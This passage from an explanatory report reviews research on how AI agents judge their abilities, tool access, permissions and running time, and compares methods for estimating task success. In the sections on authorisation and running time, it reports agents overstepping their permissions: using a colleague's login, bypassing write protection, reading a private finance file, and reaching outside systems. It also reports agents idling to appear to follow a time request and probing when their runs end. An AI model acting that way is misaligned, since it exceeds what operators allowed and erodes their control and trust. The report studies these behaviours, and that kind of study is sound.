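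Enough wrong verdicts will distort an agent's measured success rate. Suppose users misjudge 30 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures. A true success rate *p* would then appear as 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. The coding agent's 0.9 on interface fixes would appear as 0.66, while its 0.5 on database repairs would still appear as 0.5. The errors make the agent look worse than it is and shrink the gap between its strong and weak areas from 0.4 to 0.16. The team could reverse the formula if it knew the error rate, but it would normally have to check a sample of jobs to find that rate.

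Yin and colleagues told three models which of their answers to 398 questions were right. With accurate verdicts, GPT-5.5 reached a fidelity of 0.989 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.995, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.835. When 30 percent of the verdicts were wrong, GPT-5.5 fell to 0.715 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.760. Qwen2.5-7B rose slightly, to 0.886, which suggests that it was not counting the verdicts.

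All 18 models exactly reported the statistics they were given. This included Qwen2.5-7B, which couldn't reliably calculate a success rate from a list of right and wrong answers. There is little reason to leave that calculation to a model, since a team with verified outcomes can compute the rates with a short script and put them in the agent's instructions.

A model can also summarise its record well and still use it poorly. Barkan and colleagues showed models their successes and failures on earlier tasks before the models decided about new ones. All the models remained overconfident, though some, particularly the Claude models, became much less so.

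### Predicting new work

Most of these comparisons scored the profile against answers the model had already given, but an operator needs to know how the agent will do on the next job. Yin and colleagues tested this on a small scale. Their six set-ups were built on Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and could call tools while working out an answer. In each subject, the first four questions served as past work and the next four as new work.

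The cold profile predicted the new results better than the overall average from the past work in only one of the six set-ups. For the smallest model, the cold profile's average error was 0.446, compared with 0.190 for the overall average. Even profiles based on measured results in each subject didn't help much, beating the overall average in only two of the six set-ups.

The small number of questions probably explains part of this. A success rate measured on four questions has a standard error of up to 0.25, which is larger than most differences between subjects. The new results are just as noisy. Separate rates for each subject should become more useful as the record grows, but the test was too small to show when. It also included none of the large models, whose cold profiles were often more accurate.

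Exam questions are a poor substitute for an agent's work. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer and takes one step, whereas the payment repair takes many steps and may introduce new faults. The simulated users had no real business that depended on the answers, so they had no reason to notice later that one they had accepted was wrong. Real colleagues might give less feedback than the simulated users, or better feedback because the results affect them.

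A model's bias on exams may not carry over to other work. Yin and colleagues also averaged the confidence models stated in individual answers on school mathematics, short programming problems and a test of choosing the right software function to call. GPT-5.4's average confidence was 36 percentage points below its score on the programming problems and 25 points above its score on the function calls. Of the 16 models with usable figures, 12 were underconfident on at least one of the three tests and overconfident on at least one other.

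### How people compare

People aren't very good at judging their own abilities either. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with grades, test scores or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, so differences in self-rating account for only about 8 percent of the variation in performance.

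People's self-ratings correlated more strongly with their performance for specific abilities than for broad ones, at 0.28 and 0.18 on average in the seven meta-analyses that reported both. Zell and Krizan give the example of basketball, where players' ratings of their free throws should predict their free-throw performance better than ratings of their general athleticism. Someone who defines athleticism as whatever they are good at can also rate themselves highly without being wrong by their own definition. "Software engineering" is similarly open to interpretation, which is another reason to ask a coding agent about narrower kinds of work.

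Feedback seems to matter too. The highest correlation, 0.63, was for competence in a language, where learners constantly find out whether others have understood them. The lowest, 0.09, was for nonverbal skills such as judging from someone's manner whether they are lying, where people seldom learn whether they were right. Correlations were also somewhat higher for familiar and simple tasks than for unfamiliar and complex ones. Zell and Krizan didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant, and some rest on only two meta-analyses. Still, a model asked about its abilities without any context is in a similar position to people judging liars, because it has no record of how its past work turned out.

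The 0.29 for people is not comparable with the 0.06 that Blandfort and Pawar found for models. The first measures whether people who rate themselves higher than others also perform better, while the second measures whether a single model gives higher estimates for the subjects it is stronger in. A closer equivalent to the figure for people would be the correlation, across the LADDER models, between each model's average cold estimate and its actual accuracy. A rough calculation from the published figures gives 0.1, or 0.3 without DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave estimates of 0.25. With so few models, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

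A correlation also can't show overrating or underrating, because it would stay the same if everyone added 20 points to their self-rating. Zell and Krizan note that other research finds overrating more common than underrating in people, but their own synthesis doesn't measure this.

Direct comparisons of people and models on the same questions are rarer. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave a wide set of tests to 18 models and a shortened version to 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. The best model's overall score was slightly above the average of every human group, but most models scored well below people on the tests of self-awareness and of monitoring one's own thinking. The part closest to assessing one's own ability asked only whether the model could solve a particular question, so it provides little evidence about how well models know their overall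 ability profiles.

### Where the errors come from

One possible cause is that most of what a model reads about language models in training was written before it existed and describes earlier, usually weaker systems. A new model that relied on these descriptions would underrate itself, as Claude Opus 4.7 and several other strong models did. Blandfort and Pawar's results fit this idea to some extent. When models were shown the exact exam questions, their estimates for "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own accuracy almost as well (a correlation of 0.40) as their estimates for themselves did (0.43). The answers could therefore have come from a general picture of AI systems.

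That doesn't show where the picture came from. Text about earlier systems is a plausible source, but testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without such text, and neither study did so. The limits of the scale also partly explain the underrating, since a model with 93 percent accuracy can overrate itself by at most 7 points but can underrate itself by up to 93. Old text also doesn't easily explain differences between closely related models. GLM-5 underrated itself by 0.034 and its successor, GLM-5.1, by 0.374, although their accuracy was almost the same.

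A second idea is that models remember solved problems from their training text and mistake this for a general ability to solve problems of that kind. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, tried to test this with four models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model wrote 136 problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it said it could solve. The researchers then made three altered versions of each problem by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions and changing the numbers by about 15 percent. The models could either solve the altered problems or declare them infeasible, and they declared 46 to 79 percent infeasible. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' original confidence came from memory.

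The experiment shows that the models' judgements were unstable, but it doesn't establish why. Changing every number in a medical or engineering problem can make it inconsistent, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the altered problems by hand. They also didn't report whether the models could solve either version, so a model that rejected an altered problem may have been underrating itself. Nor did they establish whether the original problems had appeared in the models' training text, so the experiment is an indirect and inconclusive test of whether training on those problems caused the instability.

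People often rate themselves too highly because they like to think well of themselves, and models may have learned to describe themselves the same way. Blandfort and Pawar tested this for harmful behaviour, such as lying under pressure. On average, models put their own rate of such behaviour 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The study doesn't show whether the same happens with ability, but strong models underrated themselves in LADDER, which suggests that self-flattery isn't the main influence on ability ratings.

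Errors in using a history are better understood because Yin and colleagues varied the feedback directly. Missing feedback, wrong feedback and counting mistakes each reduced accuracy in at least some models. The evidence that the question's wording has an effect is weaker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimates of 0.25 strongly suggest that it does, but nobody has reported repeating the question with only the wording changed.

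Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that training a model to judge whether it can solve a problem can change its ability to solve it, because the same model does both. A model might learn an accurate profile of its earlier abilities but become worse at databases during the training, which would make the profile wrong. They therefore scored each model's self-assessment against its abilities after training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, gave a better balance of accurate self-assessment and preserved ability than training the model to imitate example answers.

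Blandfort and Pawar found the same problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, and the improvement didn't extend broadly to other kinds. Any later update to a model could also make a profile out of date, even one that the operator measured and supplied. The engineering team should therefore record which version of the agent its success rates came from, and measure them again when the version changes.

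## What agents know about their tools, permissions and running time

A capability profile leaves out reach, meaning what the agent can act on in its current set-up. Although people configured this reach and could write it down, the agent has only partial information about it, and some of that information may be wrong.

### Where an agent's beliefs about its reach come from

An agent gets most of its information about its tools from text in the model's instructions. For each tool, the surrounding software supplies a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) notes that adding a description to the prompt is enough to give an agent a new tool. The agent has to trust that description. If the team connects a test tool to the live payment database without updating its description, the agent will still call it a test tool.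 According to *MCPShield* (2026), developers have usually assumed that descriptions are trustworthy because the same developer built the agent and ran its tools. That assumption is weaker for tools from outside suppliers, which many agents now use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

An agent may also learn little from a tool's description about how much the tool can affect. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, contrasts narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, with general ones that control a web browser or run any code. An agent with only narrow tools can describe what it can affect fairly well by listing them, but a list isn't enough for an agent that can run any command, because what it can affect also depends on which files, passwords and network connections are available to those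 commands.

An agent also learns what it can do by trying things, but errors are easy to misread. "Access denied" could mean that the team has blocked a file or that the agent has logged in under the wrong account. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, described an agent that wrongly concluded that its login details for a phone service were invalid (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023).

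When its instructions and past results don't fully describe its set-up, a model can fall back on assumptions about typical set-ups from its training text. An agent in the METR study had to make sure that the software controlling it would restart after a crash. It guessed where the software was stored without checking, but the software wasn't on that machine. Other agents shut down their own process, or delegated work without passing on the passwords it required. These agents used early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, so the examples illustrate a kind of mistake but don't show how often current agents make it.

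### Four questions about reach

"What do you have access to?" can mean several things, and an agent may know the answer to one but not the others.

| Question | In the payment case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools exist? | Is there a tool for querying the database? | An up-to-date list of tools |
| Which actions are permitted? | May the agent change a customer's record? | A decision by the operator |
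| Is a tool needed? | Can the agent find the fault by reading the code, or must it run a query? | Success rates with and without the tool |
| What happens outside the workspace? | Will running the tests send real emails to customers? | Knowledge of the connected systems |

### Access and authorisation

An agent has access if an action would work, and authorisation if the operator has allowed it. It can have either without the other. An operator might approve a database repair without supplying the password, or an agent might find a forgotten password in an old settings file that lets it make changes the operator hasn't allowed.

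Agents receive much of their authorisation in ordinary sentences, such as "look into the double charges," which leave the limits vague. Technical permissions also don't always match what the operator intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that under MCP, approval applies to a whole tool, not to each use of it. If one tool can both read and delete payment records, approving it so that an agent can read them also lets the agent delete them.

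Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents take actions that they are able to take but not permitted to. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but not post there from the user's account. The test software didn't block the unauthorised actions, and an agent could complete every task without them. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

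Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of runs, with rates for individual set-ups ranging from 10.5 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent with GLM 5.3. Set-ups that completed more tasks didn't overstep any less, and more reasoning made almost no difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than under malicious instructions planted in their surroundings (17.6 percent). *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate, 19.51 percent, for coding agents on a separate set of harmless requests.

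Both sets of tasks were designed to provoke agents into overstepping, so these rates don't show that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday jobs. Zhang and colleagues may also have missed some cases, since they counted only unauthorised actions specified in advance. Their results cover only what agents did, so an agent that posted on the forum might still have answered correctly if asked whether it was allowed to.

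Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, program, reasoning effort and subject area. However, the agents chose when to ask, so they may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to notice.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested a situation much like the forgotten password. They took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue them by simulating the user and the tools. The agent's own login failed, and a colleague's working login was in a nearby file. The three models tested used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a write-protected file. An explicit written ban on bypassing the protection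 stopped two of the models completely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed the protection in some sessions.

Telling an agent what it is authorised to do can greatly reduce overstepping. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs when the researchers removed that statement. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a prompt that states the limits tests whether an agent can match its actions to a text, not whether it can infer the limits from the task. Similarly, an agent that correctly reports its permissions may only be repeating its instructions, and may do much worse on a case they don't mention.

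Other text that the agent reads can also look like permission. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that contextual information can inform a decision about access without granting authority. A comment in the payment code that reads "use the live database for urgent fixes" shows what a colleague once did, but the operator may never have approved it. Zhou and Zhang add that authorisation needs to be reassessed as the work changes. Permission to read payment logs while looking for the fault doesn't automatically cover changing records once the agent has found it.

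### Why an agent should not test its limits to answer a question

An operator who asks an agent "Could you change live payment records?" is asking for information and hasn't authorised it to try. The agent could find out by changing a record, but that would alter a real customer's account. Trying the forgotten password would also be unauthorised, even if the login failed, and several failed logins might lock the account or set off an alarm.

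Agents can also go too far in searching for more access. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked the agent to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. An agent built on Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

Such tests would also leave gaps, because a failed login rules out only one route at one moment. Without testing anything, the agent could truthfully answer, "My instructions list a tool for the test database. I have also seen a settings file that seems to contain a password for the live one. I haven't tried the password, and I don't know whether it works." The team can then check the password themselves, or authorise a specific test on a copy of the database.

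### Whether a tool is needed

An agent that doesn't query a database when it should may invent an answer, and one that calls tools needlessly wastes time and money. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue et al., 2026) compared the tools that models said they needed with the tools they used. Of the 1,076 tasks, 310 needed tools throughout, 398 needed none, and 368 needed them only for some parts, such as naming the capital of France and giving today's weather there. Each of 18 models could only list the tools it needed in one condition and was free to use them in the other.

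For each task, the researchers compared the model's set of tools *X* with the required set *T*:

overlap = (number of tools in both *X* and *T*) / (number of tools in either)

The overlap is 1 if both sets are empty. On tasks that need no tools, a model therefore scores 1 if it lists or calls none and 0 otherwise. The table shows six of the models, with all figures in percent. The last column gives the share of no-tool tasks that each model completed correctly.

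| Model | Tools needed: overlap when listing | Tools needed: overlap when acting | No tools needed: listed none | No tools needed: called none | No tools needed: completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 68.1 | 32.7 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.2 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 96.2 |
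| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.6 | 97.1 | 32.9 | 17.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 98.7 | 57.3 | 8.0 | 45.5 | 90.5 |

All 18 models listed almost exactly the right tools for tasks that needed tools throughout, though some models then failed to call them. Most models also usually listed tools for tasks that needed none. GPT-5 was the main exception, but on 39 percent of these tasks it correctly listed no tools and then called one. Qwen3-235B listed tools and then didn't use them, also on 39 percent of these tasks. An agent's answer about whether it needs a tool is therefore a poor guide to whether it will call one.

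The extra calls may not have been mistakes. On tasks labelled as needing no tools, seven models called none more than 40 percent of the time, and six of them completed only 59 to 61 percent of the tasks correctly. The other eleven models called tools more often, and ten of them completed 83 to 96 percent correctly. Tools may have helped with some of these tasks, or the model that graded the answers may have favoured those obtained with tools. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that using GPT-5 to create tasks may have affected that model's own scores.

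When the researchers added irrelevant tools to the list, models less often got both their judgement and their actions right. This suggests operators should leave out tools the agent won't need.

A fixed label also ignores differences between models, because one model may need a calculator for a sum that another can do unaided. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore defined need separately for each model. They had four small open models answer 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions without tools, ten times each. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it got any of the ten answers wrong. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded when the models used it.

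The models' tool use didn't match their needs on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 percent of the arithmetic problems and failed to use it when needed on 3.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B used it unnecessarily on 15.0 percent and failed to use it when needed on 39.0 percent. The standard for not needing a tool is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing it.

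Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal numerical states whether it needed a tool. For the two models they traced in detail, in most mismatches the classifier was right but the model's action was wrong, which they call a gap between knowing and doing. When they used the classifier to force or block tool calls on new questions, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent on arithmetic and from 30.5 to 19.9 percent on factual questions.

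But "knowing" may be too strong a word. The classifier shows that the model's internal states contain information related to whether it needs a tool, such as how long a sum is, but not that the model would answer correctly if an operator asked whether it needed a calculator.

### Effects outside the workspace

An agent usually sees only the text a tool returns, not the tool's other effects. Suppose a payment system's tests also send receipts by email. The agent may see "all tests passed" whether the receipts went to dummy addresses or to thousands of customers. If asked what effects the tests had, the agent can report that they passed, but it would have to inspect the email settings to say where the receipts went.

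Agents can also struggle to tell whether their surroundings are real. Lim and Neo had a language model judge which of two sessions was more realistic. It chose their artificially continued sessions over other real ones 42 percent of the time, and the original sessions over other real ones 43 percent of the time. In one continued session, Kimi K3 correctly speculated that a lock on a file might be part of a test. An agent that made the same guess in a live system could do real damage while treating the system as simulated.

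Operators can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached outside organisations' real systems, in Anthropic's case during misconfigured tests. An agent that relied on its operator's description of such a test would repeat the operator's mistake, so the operator should check independently which outside systems the set-up can connect to.

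### Running time

Reach includes the time available, so an agent asked to finish the payment repair within an hour needs a rough estimate of how long the work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that a language model learns from its training text how long tasks take people, and software can tell it the current time. But it has no direct information about its own speed or about how much time passes while it generates text. Generating the same 200 tokens (short pieces of text) might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another.

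In April 2026, Garikaparthi reported asking four models how long they would take on 68 tasks, then timing them. Most of the tasks called for a single response, which took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times. On the multi-step tasks that used tools, which were most like an agent's work, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. That figure comes from only six tasks, and the models are now old.

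*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) reports a much larger test, with 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including exam questions, programming and research. It compares Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both running in Codex. The agents had to predict how long a task would take, work for a requested time, and recall how long a finished run had taken. The recall test used only 23 of the tasks.

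The typical error in the table is the average factor by which estimates are off. For a one-hour task, estimates of 30 minutes and two hours are both off by a factor of 2.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median predicted time | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median actual time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Typical error in predicting | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
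| Typical error in following a request | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |
| Typical error in recalling, without time cues | about 2.6× | 5.4× | about 2.6× |

All three agents overestimated their running time more often than they underestimated it. Sol's predictions averaged about three times the actual time, so an operator could improve them by dividing by three. A similar correction would help much less with Fable and Astra. Their predictions averaged only 1.3 and 1.4 times the actual time, so most of their error varied from task to task. The agents didn't seem to be just repeating how long a person would take. In a preliminary study, Sol and an earlier version of Fable estimated that a skilled professional would take three to four times as long as they would.

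Astra followed requested times well but was no better than Fable at predicting how long a task would take. An agent can follow a requested time by checking a clock as it works, but to predict one it has to judge the task in advance. Fable tended to run over when asked for short times and stop early when asked for long ones. Most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other's program, so the gap came mainly from the models.

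An agent can finish on time without using the time well. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then deliberately waited. For nearly two-thirds of tasks, scores were the same at the longest and shortest requested times. An operator who asks for an hour of work should check what the agent did in that hour.

When the session record contained timestamps, Sol's estimates of how long a run had taken were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4. Much of the increase came from short exam questions, and the error without the clues was a factor of 1.7 when those questions were excluded. The system's log is a better source than the agent's memory for how long a run took.

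An agent may also not know when its operator will stop it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation into agents that probed when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. If the payment repair has to finish within an hour, the engineering team can tell the agent the deadline and give it a clock, so it doesn't need to probe for the time limit.

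## Ways to obtain a success estimate for a given task

The engineering team now wants a success estimate for the payment repair itself. The easiest way to get one is to ask the agent for a percentage. The other methods in the table can be more informative, but most need more access to the model, more past tasks with checked outcomes, or more computation.

| Method | Access needed | Past tasks with checked outcomes | Extra work on each new task |
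|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a probability | Text | None | One short answer |
| Ask whether to solve or delegate | Text | None | One short answer |
| Ask for ratings of effort and ability | Text | Some, to turn ratings into probabilities | One short answer |
| Compare repeated attempts | Text | Some, to choose a threshold | Several complete attempts |
| Train a probe on internal states | The model's activations | Thousands | Very little |
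| Train the model to assess itself | The model's weights | Thousands | One short answer |
| Score the agent's steps with a small second model | Text | Thousands of runs | A brief calculation at each step |

Companies that sell access to their strongest models often return only text, so many operators can't use probes or retrain the model.

### Asking for a probability

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and requested a confidence with each answer. One question was later dropped because its answer was disputed. On the other 99, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. These figures are far above chance but rough, because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight.

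The estimates depended on how the models were asked. When each model was shown its own answer in a separate request and asked for the probability that it was correct, Claude's AUROC was 0.959 and DeepSeek's was 0.920. DeepSeek's estimates averaged only 78 percent, although 91 percent of its answers were correct. By contrast, the confidence it had given alongside its answers was close to its accuracy. Meyer and colleagues then reworded the separate request, once as a paraphrase and once to ask for the probability that the answer was wrong. The change in wording alone moved between 4 and 9 percent of the estimates across a threshold of 0.8. An operator who delegates work only when the estimate is above 80 percent should therefore use the same prompt every time.

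Marking errors can also make a model look overconfident. The automatic marking in this study rejected several correct answers because they included an extra name or a different form of a name. After Meyer and colleagues corrected these errors by hand, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86 to 91 percent and Claude's from 88 to 92 percent. In the same way, a faulty test that rejects a correct payment repair would make a good estimate look too high.

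### Asking whether to solve or delegate

Operators often need a decision more than a number, and they can ask the agent whether it will do the task itself or pass it to a stronger model. The answer doesn't show what chance of success the agent requires before it keeps a task, so "I'll do it myself" could mean a 90 percent chance or a 30 percent chance.

Yang and colleagues had models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, choose whether to solve or delegate each of 490 maths problems. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right, and the Qwen3 models chose to solve nearly all of them. On 722 Python problems, two small Qwen3 models each delegated at most two, although they solved only 8 and 17 percent of the hard ones. The instructions set no penalty for failure, so these choices may partly reflect a willingness to try rather than an expectation of success.

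To score such decisions, someone has to define which questions a model can solve. Yang and colleagues had each model attempt every question five times. They counted a maths problem as solvable if any of the five answers was correct. For science questions, which had about ten options each, they required at least three correct answers. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the probabilities of a "solvable" label are

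any of five: 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

most of five: 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Chance of success on one attempt | Solvable under "any of five" | Solvable under "most of five" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 94% |

The science questions needed the stricter rule, as the first row shows. A model that guessed among ten options would be right 10 percent of the time, so the "any of five" rule would label 41 percent of the questions solvable.

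"Solve" also means something different under each rule. Under "any of five", a question is more likely than not to count as solvable once *p* passes 13 percent. That suits an operator who can try repeatedly on a test copy. An operator who will run the payment repair only once needs to know *p* itself, because a "solve" prediction can be correct under this rule even when *p* is only 20 percent.

Accuracy is a poor score for these decisions because one of the two choices is usually correct much more often than the other. If a model can solve 80 of 100 questions and always chooses to solve, 80 percent of its decisions are right, but it never identifies a question it should delegate. Yang and colleagues therefore use *macro F1*. For "solve", F1 combines the share of "solve" decisions that were right with the share of solvable questions the model chose to solve. F1 for "delegate" works the same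 way. Macro F1 is the average of the two, and a perfect score is 1. The model in the example above gets 0.89 for "solve", zero for "delegate" and 0.44 overall.

### Rating effort and ability separately

Other questions may be more informative than "How confident are you?" Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested alternatives from appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate their situation. They gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight fields, including coding, science and translation. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to its goals and confidence from 1 to 10. The prompt didn't define these terms.

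Ratings of effort and ability predicted success as well as or better than confidence in most settings, and high effort ratings predicted failure. On standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 0.101 AUROC for the three closed models and 0.084 for the nine open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 0.067 for the closed models and 0.089 for the open ones. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance predicted little.

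Part of this gain comes from how the comparison was made. Confidence was one of the seven ratings, so the best of the seven could never score below it. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results also favours one that scored well by chance, whereas an operator has to choose in advance. Still, effort was the best rating more often than any other, and adding it to confidence improved the prediction of failure for every model. Effort did best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on tasks that mainly needed recall.

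These ratings also did as well as more elaborate ways of asking for confidence. For GPT-5.2 mini, a plain ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.88 when asking for confidence at each step of the solution and 0.89 when asking for four guesses with a confidence for each.

An effort rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't correspond to a particular probability of success, so an operator needs past outcomes to convert it into one, and also to combine several ratings. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues averaged all seven ratings, the AUROC was 0.07 to 0.12 lower than with confidence alone. A statistical model that learned from past outcomes how much weight to give each rating raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17.

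All of those ratings came after the answer, but an operator deciding whether to delegate needs a rating beforehand. In another test on the hard tasks, six models could decline to answer. Some first had to consider their confidence, effort, ability, or all three. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that the models got right.

| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered confidence first | Considered effort first | Considered all three first |
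|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Considering effort helped Claude a good deal and DeepSeek a little, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 mini and slightly hurt Llama compared with confidence. Gemini hardly improved. Its advance ratings gave some indication of which questions it would get wrong, but it seldom declined those questions. An operator of such a model could collect its ratings and apply a threshold to them instead of letting the model decide.

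### Comparing repeated attempts

If a model gives the same answer to a question five times, the answer is more likely to be right than if it gives five different ones. The simplest measure, *self-consistency*, is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. *Semantic entropy* also takes account of how the other answers are spread. In the version that Yang and colleagues used, *f* is the share of attempts giving each distinct answer, *K* is the number of attempts, and

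confidence = 1 − *H* / log *K*, where *H* = −Σ *f* log *f*.

If three of five attempts agree, self-consistency is 0.6 whether or not the other two agree with each other. The entropy measure is 0.58 if those two agree and 0.41 if they differ.

Both measures need only text, though an operator still has to decide how much agreement is enough. Yang and colleagues chose each threshold using 500 questions with known answers. The table compares macro F1 for two small models. The last row is for models trained by reinforcement learning to choose between solving and delegating.

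| | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, science | OLMo2-7B, maths | OLMo2-7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained method that uses only the question | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Confidence stated with one answer | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the least likely token in one answer | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, five answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Self-consistency, five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
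| Trained to decide from the question | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Agreement among five answers was much more informative than a stated confidence. For Qwen3-4B on maths, token probabilities from a single answer did nearly as well as agreement with a fifth of the compute, but many commercial models don't provide them. Generating more answers didn't always help. When Qwen3-4B gave ten answers instead of five, its self-consistency score rose from 0.75 to 0.77 on science but fell from 0.78 to 0.74 on maths.

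The trivia study found the opposite ranking. Agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude, well below the AUROC of their stated confidence. All three further answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight. The subject matter may explain some of the difference between the studies. Slips in a calculation tend to produce different wrong numbers, whereas a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it every time. The studies also used different models, and stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness for the small models in Yang and colleagues' test.

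Five attempts at the payment repair would require five complete runs. The resulting patches would also be harder to compare than numbers, because two patches can look different and both work. The team would have to run the same tests on all five, and after that it might do better to keep a patch that passes.

### Reading internal states

Cheng and colleagues used classifiers known as *probes* to predict whether a model needed a tool. A probe can also predict success if its developer trains it on the model's internal states for many past questions and a record of which ones the model solved. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to what the model needs to process a new question.

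Yang and colleagues trained probes on the states of two small Qwen3 models after the models had read a question but before they answered. The probes had a macro F1 of 0.70 and 0.71 on maths and 0.55 and 0.56 on science. In the same set of runs, models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85 on maths and 0.66 and 0.67 on science. But a probe leaves the model unchanged, so it can't damage the ability it is meant to predict.

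### Training a model to assess itself

Yang and colleagues found that training the model itself gave better decisions. They took the training labels from the original model's five attempts at each question. Because training can change a model's abilities, they scored each trained model's decisions against five new attempts by that model at every test question.

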